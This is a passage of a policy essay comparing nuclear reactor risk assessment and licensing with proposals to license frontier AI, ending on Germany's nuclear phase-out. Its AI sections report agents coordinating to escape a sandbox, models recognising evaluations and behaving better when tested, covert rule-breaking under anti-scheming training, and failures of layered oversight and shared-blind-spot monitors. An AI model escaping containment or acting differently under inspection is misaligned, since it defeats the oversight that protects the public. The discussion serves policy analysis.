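The shared cause accounts for more than two-thirds of this result. An analyst who left it out would estimate the frequency at about 3 in a million and think the plant more than three times safer than it is.

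In a real assessment, analysts repeat this work for thousands of sequences, including those that start with fires, floods and earthquakes, and add up the results. In further stages, they estimate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

Engineers can use the method to estimate the likelihood of an accident that nobody has ever seen, because they have seen the smaller failures that would cause it. Pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to be counted. Estimates of how often people make errors and how likely buildings are to fail in an earthquake depend more on judgement.

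Even the first full assessment, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, changed engineers' minds. They had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but the study found that small breaks could contribute more to the total risk because they were more likely. It also drew attention to operators' mistakes and to failures with a shared cause. Later assessments showed the danger of losing all alternating-current power, as in the example above, and in 1988 the NRC began requiring every plant to be able to withstand such a loss for a set time.

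### Goals, benchmarks and binding rules

The NRC's 1986 policy statement set out how safe a nuclear plant should be. Living near a plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that from competing ways of generating electricity. Two numerical objectives support these goals. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the fatal cancer risk from all other causes. About 1 in 2,000 Americans died in an accident each year at the time, so the first objective allows a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

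Health effects are hard to calculate, so the NRC usually relies on two simpler benchmarks. Core damage should happen no more than about once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). A large early release, in which a lot of radioactive material escapes before people nearby have time to leave, should happen no more than about once in 100,000 reactor-years. According to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the industry, a plant that barely met these benchmarks would still be well within the 1986 objectives.

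| Standard | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate protection of the public | none | binding law |
| NRC regulations and licence conditions | many detailed requirements | binding |
| Health objectives of 1986 | 0.1% of other accident or cancer risks | policy goal |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | benchmark |
| Large early release | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | benchmark |

Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, told the NRC's commissioners that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it had influenced many of their decisions. A plant must therefore obey every regulation however low its calculated core damage frequency is, and a frequency above 1 in 10,000 per year does not automatically break the law. Applicants for a new reactor design have to describe their risk assessment and its results, but the NRC does not base its decision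 on the calculated risk alone. It uses the benchmarks more directly when an owner wants to change an existing plant, and it considers an increase in core damage frequency of 1 in a million per year small.

The benchmark for core damage applies to a single reactor, and the world has more than 400. If 400 reactors each had a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of accidents would be 400 × 1/10,000 = 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years on average. Any given 25-year period would have a 63% chance of at least one accident, and a person who lived to 80 would almost certainly live through one. Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark have both cited reactor standards in arguing that AI companies should calculate their risks too, but meltdowns could still happen even if every reactor met those standards.

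### Comparing the calculations with the record

Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of core damage frequency for 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of 1 in 20,000.

Three accidents dominate the actual record. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open in 1979, and operators who misunderstood what was happening cut back the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a power surge during a test in 1986 blew the reactor apart. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami in 2011 flooded the backup power equipment, and three reactors melted down. Siu and colleagues give these figures for what followed, with radioactivity in terabecquerels:

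| Accident | Radioactive iodine released | Release began after | Evacuation began after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | 0.55 | 3 hours | 54 hours |
| Chernobyl | 1,200,000 | almost no time | 10.5 hours |
| Fukushima | 130,000 | 15 hours (first reactor) | 6 hours |

About half the core melted at Three Mile Island, yet Chernobyl released some two million times as much radioactive iodine. Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, which held, while Chernobyl had nothing comparable. Core damage is therefore a warning of a public disaster but need not lead to one. Siu and colleagues count Chernobyl as the only large early release so far. They exclude Fukushima because the evacuation there began before the first release.

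One count they cite also includes the 1966 partial meltdown of Fermi 1, a small reactor near Detroit, and lists Fukushima as three accidents. That makes six accidents in the 15,400 reactor-years up to 2012, or one in about 2,600, nearly eight times the median rate calculated for American plants. Adding roughly 400 reactor-years a year since then brings the total to about 21,000 by late 2026, with no further meltdown. The rate is then one in 3,500, or one in about 5,300 if Fukushima counts as a single accident.

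Siu and colleagues reject this as a test of the calculations because it treats all reactors as identical. Chernobyl's design was very different from American ones, and American owners made many changes after Three Mile Island. The American record alone, with one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, is also too short to settle the question. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year throughout, there would still have been a 17% chance of at least one accident, so Three Mile Island does not show that the figure is wrong.

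If every reactor worldwide had met the benchmark of 1 in 10,000, the chance of four or more separate accidents by 2012 would have been only about 7%. The world's reactors therefore probably fell short of the benchmark on average. Many of them started up before anyone had calculated their risk, so the shortfall counts more against the reactors than against the method of calculating risk.

But if plants differ too much for their accidents to test the calculations, then years without accidents can't confirm the calculations either. Nobody will ever run one unchanged plant for 20,000 years, so trust in the result has to come from data on components, outside reviews and close study of near misses.

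All of these can miss something. In older assessments that reported a range of uncertainty, the high estimate was typically at least about ten times the low one, and the range generally covered doubts about the failure rates but not about whether the model was right. Most assessments also leave out sabotage and the effects of ageing. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, has objected that they ignore the used fuel that plants store in pools, which is also a serious hazard. Critics complained after 2011 that no assessment had predicted what happened at Fukushima. Siu and colleagues reply that an assessment ranks possible accidents and does not forecast the next one, but they concede that methods for tsunamis are less mature than those for failures inside the plant. As in the worked example, a shared cause was important at Fukushima, where one wave disabled equipment that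 was supposed to back up other equipment.

In a study of five plants published in 1990, the NRC warned readers to treat core damage frequencies below 1 in 100,000 per year with caution, because the assessments might have missed something. Estimates for new designs now run from about 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 25 million per year. These figures are good evidence that a new design is safer than an old one, but much weaker evidence that it will melt down only once in 25 million years.

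Assessments have improved largely because things went wrong. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975 led engineers to model fires in detail. French analysts later found that a shut-down reactor could sometimes be about as risky as one at full power.

### Reactors before risk assessment

Regulators licensed the first generations of reactors without this kind of calculation. The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general method in 1967, and the first full assessment followed in 1975. By then the American government had already approved construction of most of the plants operating there today.

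At first it relied on distance. In 1950, government advisers proposed an empty zone around each reactor with a radius in miles of

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

where *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A large modern reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, so its zone would stretch about 17 miles in every direction. Power companies wanted to build closer to their customers than that. Designers offered strong containment buildings, and regulators came to accept these as a partial substitute for distance. By 1962 a reactor was running at Indian Point, about 25 miles from the edge of New York City.

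A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst reactor accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, but nobody could say how likely such an accident was. This worried private insurers, who would cover only $60 million per plant. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's total liability at $560 million, 8% of the damage in the study's worst case. Losses above the cap would have fallen on the victims unless Congress chose to pay. The law is still in force, and the cap is now about $16 billion, most of which reactor owners would contribute jointly after an accident.

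This history complicates the claim that society refuses reactors that nobody can show to be safe. For about 20 years, the government accepted reactors without knowing how often they would fail, and it shifted part of the financial risk to the public. Its judgement still had a physical basis, because engineers knew what a reactor contained, roughly how much of it could escape and how far the wind might carry it. They could therefore plan for the worst accident without knowing its probability.

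### Did licensing stop construction?

The opposite complaint, that the NRC demands far too much, is now official American policy. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It says that between 1954 and 1978 the government authorised the construction of 133 reactors that were later completed. Since then, according to the order, the NRC has authorised far fewer, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. The order accuses the NRC of guarding against "the most remote risks" without regard to the cost, and of charging applicants by the hour for slow reviews.

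The order gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations. The NRC must decide on new reactors within 18 months, and on keeping existing reactors running within a year. It also had to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation does harm in proportion to its size.

In March 2026 the NRC finished Part 53, an optional set of rules that suits any type of reactor. Campbell (2026) explains in *Navigating Nuclear* that risk assessment largely supplements the other evidence under the older rules but is central under Part 53, where applicants propose their own risk measures and targets. The 1986 health objectives are still not binding. The pro-nuclear Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that most applicants will fall back on the familiar benchmarks anyway, which leaves the industry with a standard that nobody has written down clearly.

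In July 2026 the NRC proposed a much broader, 553-page overhaul of how it licenses and oversees plants. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, expected a final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, which is later than the order allowed. In October the NRC completed a rule that lets applicants reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports objections that this could bypass independent civilian oversight, and the NRC's reply that it will still review every application itself. New deadlines for contested hearings apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026) reports that the NRC narrowed the role of its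 committee of outside experts in November.

Supporters can point to quicker decisions. POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) lists a construction permit for the company TerraPower in Wyoming, the first for a commercial advanced reactor in decades, and a licence renewal that took less than 12 months. Critics worry about who will do the reviews. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks", and the White House plans to cut nearly 200 more jobs.

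The order's figures do not show that licensing stopped construction. Power companies were already cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and borrowing became expensive. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, and companies have completed only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for more than $30 billion. The owners of two other licensed reactors, in South Carolina, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Regulation may still have contributed to costs like these, since a change the NRC requires during construction can force a builder to redo finished work. The order also tells the NRC to set a high bar for demanding such changes.

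## Whether AI could meet a reactor's standard of proof

Frontier AI has no equivalent of a core damage frequency, and two well-known scientists argue that companies should have to produce one before they go further. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said in a November 2025 debate (Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*) that a reactor's builder must show a meltdown risk below one in 10,000 years "to even get permission to start building it". In Whitworth's interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Stuart Russell uses a much stricter figure for the acceptable chance of a meltdown, one in 10 million a year. Because extinction would be far worse, he sets its limit at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, and concludes that AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

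### Why the two figures differ

Tegmark's figure is the NRC's benchmark for core damage at a single reactor. He presents it as a legal requirement, but the binding standard in American law is "adequate protection", which has no number. Russell's figure is a thousand times stricter than that benchmark, and a hundred times stricter than the NRC's benchmark for a large early release. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports that he has attributed his figure to European plants. The closest European match is probably in the *Safety Assessment Principles* of Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which set a target of one in 10 million a year for accidents that would kill 100 people or more, with an outer limit of one in 100,000. Tegmark's figure therefore covers damage to the fuel, which released very little radioactivity at Three Mile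 Island, while Russell's fits a public disaster. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that Russell used a looser figure in Munich, where he put the accepted yearly risk of a meltdown at one in a million.

The ratio Russell gave is at least ten times too low for the estimates Whitworth quotes from three company heads. Google's Sundar Pichai put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, Elon Musk at 20% and Amodei at 25%. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives 10 million, and dividing 25% by one in a billion gives 250 million. Russell has given higher ratios elsewhere, 10 million in Munich and 10 to 50 million in New Delhi, where he added that some engineers at the leading companies had told him the chance was 60% or 70%.

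But all these calculations divide a total risk by a yearly limit, and a 10% estimate is for the total risk, not the risk each year. Spread over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% a year, or a million times Russell's looser limit. Spread over a century, it is about 0.1% a year, or 100,000 times that limit. His original ratio is therefore about right for a 10% estimate if the danger lasts between ten and a hundred years.

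Russell does not derive the limit. He sets it ten or a hundred times lower than the limit for a meltdown because extinction is worse, but extinction is worse by much more than that. He puts Chernobyl's death toll at around 4,000 in Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, and extinction would kill about two million times as many people. A limit lowered in proportion to the deaths would be one in 20 trillion a year, which no one could ever demonstrate. The comparison with an asteroid, which The New World also reports, is easier to defend because it requires that AI add no more danger than nature already does.

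The table compares two estimates with several possible limits, spreading each estimate over ten years. One is the 10% figure. The other comes from Dean Ball, Tegmark's opponent in the debate, who put the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people at about 0.01%.

| Yearly limit | Where it comes from | A 10% risk | Ball's 0.01% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | NRC benchmark for core damage; Tegmark's figure | 100 times too high | within the limit |
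| 1 in 2 million | NRC's 1986 objective for a neighbour's risk of prompt death | 20,000 times too high | 20 times too high |
| 1 in 10 million | Russell's figure for a meltdown | 100,000 times too high | 100 times too high |
| 1 in 100 million | Russell's looser limit for extinction | 1 million times too high | 1,000 times too high |
| 1 in a billion | Russell's stricter limit for extinction | 10 million times too high | 10,000 times too high |

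The 1986 objective is perhaps the fairest of these comparisons, since it concerns the chance that a person living near a plant will be killed, and AI would expose everyone to such a risk. Ball opposes a ban, yet his own estimate would fail that objective. It meets only the benchmark for core damage, which the NRC never intended for an event that could kill everyone. Both estimates are guesses, though, and a regulator would reject an application that contained either of them, because neither rests on data comparable to a count of failed pumps.

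### Tegmark against Ball

Ball is a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The motion was the Statement on Superintelligence, and he challenged the term "superintelligence", saying that a ban would need a statute that defined it. He described a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, reasons about law and writes code better than any person, and speeds up AI research. He expected something like it by about 2030 and saw no inherent danger in it, but a law against superintelligence might well forbid it.

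Tegmark replied that instead of defining superintelligence, the law could list harms, such as teaching terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrowing the American government, and require a company to persuade independent experts that its system would not cause them. He compared this to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines in the United States. The FDA makes companies measure all of a drug's side effects and benefits, and experts with no financial stake weigh them. It has no special rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs, as thalidomide did.

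Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because the United States avoided most of the harm when an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety.

Ball pointed out that Tegmark was now describing a licensing system, and Tegmark agreed. Tegmark said the Statement was deliberately vague. People agreed that child pornography should be illegal before lawyers settled how to define it, he argued, and he hoped for the same order here. That is a reasonable defence of a petition, but a legislator would still have to decide which systems need a licence. Tegmark's test is whether plausible experts think a system could cause harm, and that test would itself need defining.

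Ball said that most systems of advance approval do not ask anyone to prove a negative. An aircraft maker, he said, shows that the metal in a turbine blade meets a technical standard, that its suppliers meet theirs, and that somebody in the company is in charge of managing risk, but never proves that its plane won't crash. Tegmark agreed, but thought that the government mainly wants an overall result, such as the average number of flying hours between failures, and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Reactors were his best example. Ball doubted that regulators give companies that much freedom, and asked what a company could affirmatively state about a system that people can use for almost anything.

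Nuclear practice supports both Tegmark and Ball. The NRC has detailed rules for a plant's parts and a benchmark for the whole plant, and engineers can calculate the figure for the whole plant only because they have data on the parts. Tegmark wants the equivalent of the whole-plant figure for AI, and Ball is in effect asking what data on parts it would be calculated from.

Ball also argued from AI's generality that governments should regulate uses, as they generally do with other technologies. A sandwich shop must follow health rules, but nobody regulates the computers that help deliver its ham. To prevent biological weapons, he preferred controls at physical chokepoints, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen orders. He thought standards for the models themselves would develop from a decade or more of experience. Tegmark answered that learning from mistakes worked for fire and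 cars but fails when even one mistake is too many, which is why people are barred from buying hydrogen bombs rather than sued after using them. He would keep the ordinary approach for most AI, including self-driving cars and programs that predict protein shapes. Screening DNA orders would hinder a terrorist whichever model he had used, but it would do little about a system that escapes control by means that don't involve ordering DNA.

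Ball first said that a developer should be free to release a new technology unless it acts recklessly or with gross negligence, since courts can make it pay for harm. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded the point and added that a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave the victims mostly uncompensated, so the largest risks call for something beyond lawsuits. He still maintained that nobody had explained persuasively how AI would cause extinction. Congress faced the same gap between potential damage and companies' assets when it capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, but reactors already needed a licence.

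Ball's most practical worry was that licensing could serve interests other than safety. If the nine Supreme Court justices had to vote on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would oppose the law but not fear the result, because he expected all nine to vote for release. But a real agency would answer to unions, professions and companies that AI threatens, and they could use it as a "cudgel" against a safe model that put people out of work. Licensing might also lock in today's assumptions. Ball said the FDA's large trials are poorly suited to modern personalised treatments because they measure average effects across many patients, and the people who run the trials have an interest in keeping them.

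Tegmark agreed that the danger was real. He said the Statement's signatories included military officers worried about loss of control, politicians worried about workers, and clergy worried about human dignity. He proposed starting with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the American government. This is a fair answer to Ball if the statute requires nothing more. The proposal also drops the Statement's condition of public buy-in.

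### What the calculation would need

Tegmark's light requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. The heat in a reactor's core, the amount of radioactive material and the behaviour of steam all follow physical laws that people have tested for a century, so an engineer can list what might go wrong and set an upper limit on the damage. No comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do from its weights. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes the key risks as poorly understood and speculative, and thinks that a mature understanding could easily take decades.

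AI has one advantage over reactors in measuring failure rates, because software trials are cheap. A company that ran 30,000 independent trials without a failure could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000 per trial. To be as confident that the rate was below one in 100 million, it would need about 300 million trials without a failure, which a large company could perhaps afford. Yet if people then used the model a billion times a day, one failure in 100 million uses would still mean ten failures a day. And the company could count only failures it had thought to test for. Engineers know that a pump's failure to start can contribute to a meltdown, but nobody has a fault tree showing how a model's small lapses could lead to a loss of control.

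Tegmark has helped with one attempt to calculate part of such a tree. He and three MIT graduate students studied a plan for controlling superintelligence in which a trusted system supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises a stronger one still. In the debate he said that even their most optimistic scenario failed 92% of the time. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels and colleagues, 2025), reports a wider range of results. With a fixed gap in ability between supervisor and supervised, oversight succeeded from about 9% to about 52% of the time, depending on which of four games the systems played. These were small-scale tests of the method, and they fall far short of establishing a failure rate for a real laboratory.

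Shared causes of failure, like the dirty fuel that could disable both diesel generators, are probably a worse problem for AI. Suppose a company uses two copies of a model to check the actions of a third, and each check misses one bad action in 50. If the checks were independent, both would miss only one in 2,500. But the copies have the same weights and much the same blind spots, so in the worst case both would still miss one in 50.

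A reactor also keeps the design its regulator approved, and its owner may need permission to change it. Developers replace frontier models within months, and customers connect them to new tools and data in the meantime. Evidence about last year's model, or about this year's model without internet access, may not apply to the model in use.

Containment made the difference between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. AI developers have sandboxes, sealed computing environments meant to let a model act without reaching anything outside. Rebecca Gibbons's article in War on the Rocks describes how one failed in July 2026, in the incident that ended at Hugging Face. OpenAI had put tens of thousands of agents into a sandbox with a task that its designers thought impossible. The agents turned a storage area into a message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided into teams, and found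 a weakness that let them out to the internet. AI agents can search for weaknesses in a sandbox, unlike the pressure and heat that a containment building has to withstand.

Gibbons mainly discusses the popular comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which she finds misleading on several points. The American military works towards what it calls surety, meaning that weapons are safe, secure and under positive control, while AI companies earn money by spreading their product as widely as possible. An American president who can launch missiles was elected, and Congress can impeach him or officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas the head of an AI company answers to investors. Gibbons concludes that surety looks much easier to achieve for warheads than for models, and calls for rules that bind every company. Her criticism makes the analogy less reassuring, but it does not weaken the demand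 for proof. Her point about distribution also distinguishes AI from reactors, since no utility ships its fuel to the public.

The deepest difference may be that an AI model, unlike a valve, might behave differently when it is being inspected. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before he left, warns that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell test transcripts from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

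Apollo Research and OpenAI found signs of the second half in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, which cut the rate in their tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved less when it thought so. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, and those 300 million clean trials would be much weaker evidence than they seem.

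### Safety cases for AI

Britain's nuclear industry has long used safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) adapts the idea to AI and sets out four arguments a developer might make: that the system is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe.

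Only the argument from weakness is currently sound, and it resembles the way early regulators planned for a reactor's worst accident without knowing its probability. It stops working once models become capable enough to do serious harm. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon. Although the company had not shown that the model was dangerous, it could no longer rely on the argument from weakness and moved to an argument from controls. That argument needs the kind of containment that failed in 2026.

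By 2026, California and New York required frontier developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models' abilities and risks, as Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes. Anthropic wanted the law to add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. These documents contain some of the material for a safety case, but no regulator can send them back if it finds them unconvincing. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds the companies' risk reports enlightening and often alarming, but doubts that anyone could write requirements for them that a careless company would find hard to game. Robinson, whose job was to write such reports, thinks the companies lack the redundancy and rigour of a power plant, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

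Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, has pressed for nuclear-style rigour. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), she argues that AI developers confuse safety with alignment, and that nobody can assess a system's risk without first specifying the conditions in which it will operate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), she and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety groups have replaced established methods with vaguer ones of their own, and have cited an arms race and speculative extinction risks to justify lower standards, above all for military systems. She wants those systems to meet the risk thresholds that society already applies to other dangerous machines.

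Khlaaf and Ball both start from the fact that a general-purpose model has no fixed use to assess. Ball takes this as a reason not to license the model, while Khlaaf takes it as a reason to keep the model out of any setting where a failure could kill people until someone has done the assessment. Her argument does little to support a campaign against superintelligence, which she regards as a distraction, but it shows that one can demand the standard of evidence required of reactors without believing any forecast of doom.

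### A licence that nobody can obtain

If no developer can meet the standard of proof, a licensing requirement works as a ban until one can. Russell accepts this. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says he wants "a barrier across the track", which a company may cross only when it demonstrates the necessary safety properties. How long the ban lasts depends on the level of proof required. If Karnofsky is right that rigorous risk assessment could take decades, Russell's limit could halt development for that long.

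The barrier would not stop all AI development. Russell has suggested that governments set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, as NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports. A developer could then get a modest model approved by arguing that it is too weak to do great harm. At some higher level of capability that argument would fail, and development would stop there until somebody had a better one. That level would depend on the tests, and nobody can say in advance exactly what it would be.

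Supporters of a ban favour a licensing requirement for several reasons. It specifies when the ban would lift, which is when a system meets the standard of proof. It would also give companies a reason to pay for safety research. Tegmark estimates that the leading AI companies spend perhaps 1% of their budgets on safety, far less than drug companies spend on trials. He attributes the difference to incentives, since a drug company that finishes its trials first makes a fortune and an AI company gets no similar reward. Licensing is also politically familiar because people already expect it for aircraft and medicines.

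Opponents think this standard would amount to a ban without its supporters having to win the argument for one. Ball thinks that supporters of any system of advance approval bear a heavy burden of proof themselves, and that they have not met it for this one. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, goes further. It argues that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to resemble electricity or the internet, and that resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from harm, is a better defence against catastrophe. Some opponents also fear that the few people allowed to do the necessary research would hold a monopoly.

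Karnofsky proposes a middle course between these positions. He wants companies to adopt rough safety commitments when they release early products, and to revise them constantly. He wants policymakers to encourage this instead of waiting for mature methods or imposing detailed rules. This is the quickest way to improve practice, but the NRC would not accept it from a reactor's owner, and it gives protection only if the first serious failure is one that people can learn from.

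Supporters have a reason to be wary of licensing as well. An agency can loosen a standard gradually, without the vote needed to repeal a ban. If its statute used a phrase as open-ended as "adequate protection", an AI agency could license a superintelligence on evidence that Russell would consider absurd.

### Existing and proposed rules

No rule in force works like a reactor licence. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called that month for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

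The government then went beyond the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, a tool for keeping technology from foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Gilman, the models had been released three days earlier and had shown alarming skill at cyberattacks in testing. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement.

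The government can evidently stop a model within days. But it acted after the release and on its own initiative, so Anthropic never clearly bore the burden of proof. In early November, according to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. A reactor's owner, by contrast, knows what the regulator expects, and the public can read most of the application.

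The European Union's AI Act sets out published rules and requires more of developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times DeepSeek-R1's total. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the developer does not need approval before training or releasing a model, and the Act does not specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe.

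Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026 comes closer to a licence than either. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives its five principles in detail:

- Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks when they start training a new model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release, and would have to publish serious incidents.
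- The government, or auditors it approves, would test the models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A model with greatly improved abilities could not help to improve its successor for about 60 to 90 days, and the agency in charge could extend the wait.
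- Models that reached a given level of ability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, and the authorities could block training or deployment if they did not.

Amodei would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. A company that obeyed the rules could still be liable for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. He would therefore use both rules and liability, the two instruments Ball and Tegmark argued over.

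| | What the developer must do first | Who has to act to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licence | win the regulator's approval | nobody: without approval, there is no plant |
| US framework of June 2026 | nothing compulsory | the government |
| EU AI Act | notify, test, and assess and reduce risks | the European Commission |
| Amodei's outline | assess risks, undergo tests, wait before building a successor | the authorities, if a model falls short |

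The last of Amodei's principles could develop into a licensing system, because it ties permission to a standard that rises with an AI system's abilities. As Mynavi News describes it, though, work would go ahead unless the authorities blocked it. This difference from a licence matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it now usually is. An NRC official who cannot tell whether a plant is safe withholds the licence, but an official under Amodei's rules could stop work only after deciding that the risk was unacceptable or that a standard had not been met.

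Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the outline voluntarily. It postponed the start of training on its next model from November to January 2027 to protect the weights better and improve alignment, and says it will wait longer if the improvements fall short. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* compares Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for further research to a control rod, the part of a reactor that slows the chain reaction. Mowshowitz praises the promise of embedded evaluators but reports that companies have not given them the full access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. A nuclear plant's licence is conditional on access for NRC inspectors, so they do not depend on the owner's goodwill.

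## What happened when countries halted nuclear power

A ban would halt frontier AI, and so would a licence that no developer could obtain. Several governments have halted nuclear power, and their experience is the best available evidence on the downsides of such a halt and whether it ends. Germany closed reactors that were running well. Japan switched off all of its reactors and has restarted some. California let existing plants run but stopped companies from building more.

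### Germany's three-month moratorium

Germans protested against nuclear power in the 1970s, and opposition grew after fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close the existing ones by 2022. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government postponed the last closures into the 2030s.

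The Fukushima accident began on 11 March 2011. Within days, Merkel suspended the extensions for three months and took eight older reactors offline for testing. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) reports that about 250,000 people joined protests in the following days and weeks. In May, the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against floods and power failures. A separate ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within ten years, and the government returned to a version of the old plan within the three months. The resulting law took effect in August.

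| Year | Reactors closed | Reactors left |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 8 | 9 |
| 2015 | 1 | 8 |
| 2017 | 1 | 7 |
| 2019 | 1 | 6 |
| 2021 | 3 | 3 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |

Germany's last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022, but the government kept them running until April 2023 because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Public opinion had turned by then. In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of residents supported the phase-out, but in an April 2023 poll for the broadcaster ARD, 59% thought the final closures were wrong.

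The halt has outlasted that support. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called it "irreversible", though he considers it a mistake, as El Periódico's *Merz defiende que el adiós de Alemania a la energía nuclear* (2026) reports. The main obstacle to a restart is political. ERR's *Merz*, an Estonian news report, explains that he would need a majority in parliament, but his Social Democratic partners are opposed and he refuses to work with the far-right AfD, whose votes could replace theirs. The AfD proposed a restart in March 2026, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026).

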